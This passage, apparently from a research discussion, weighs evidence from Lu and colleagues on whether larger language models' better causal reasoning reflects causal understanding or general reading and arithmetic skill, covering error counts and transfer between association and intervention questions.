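Some evidence already bears on the top row. Lu and colleagues counted mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation separately from calculation errors, and larger models made fewer of the first kind. That is hard to explain if only reading and arithmetic improve. But they did not compare these mistakes with similar ones on non-causal problems, so we can't tell from this result which of the other two views is right.

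Lu and colleagues also trained models on one level of question and tested them on another. Training on a different level generally put larger models at less of a disadvantage than smaller ones, so larger models applied more of what they learned from association questions to intervention questions. This fits the view that general reasoning accounts for most of the models' performance. But questions at both levels require reading the same kind of graph and adding up probabilities, so training on either level would teach a model much of what it needs for the other.
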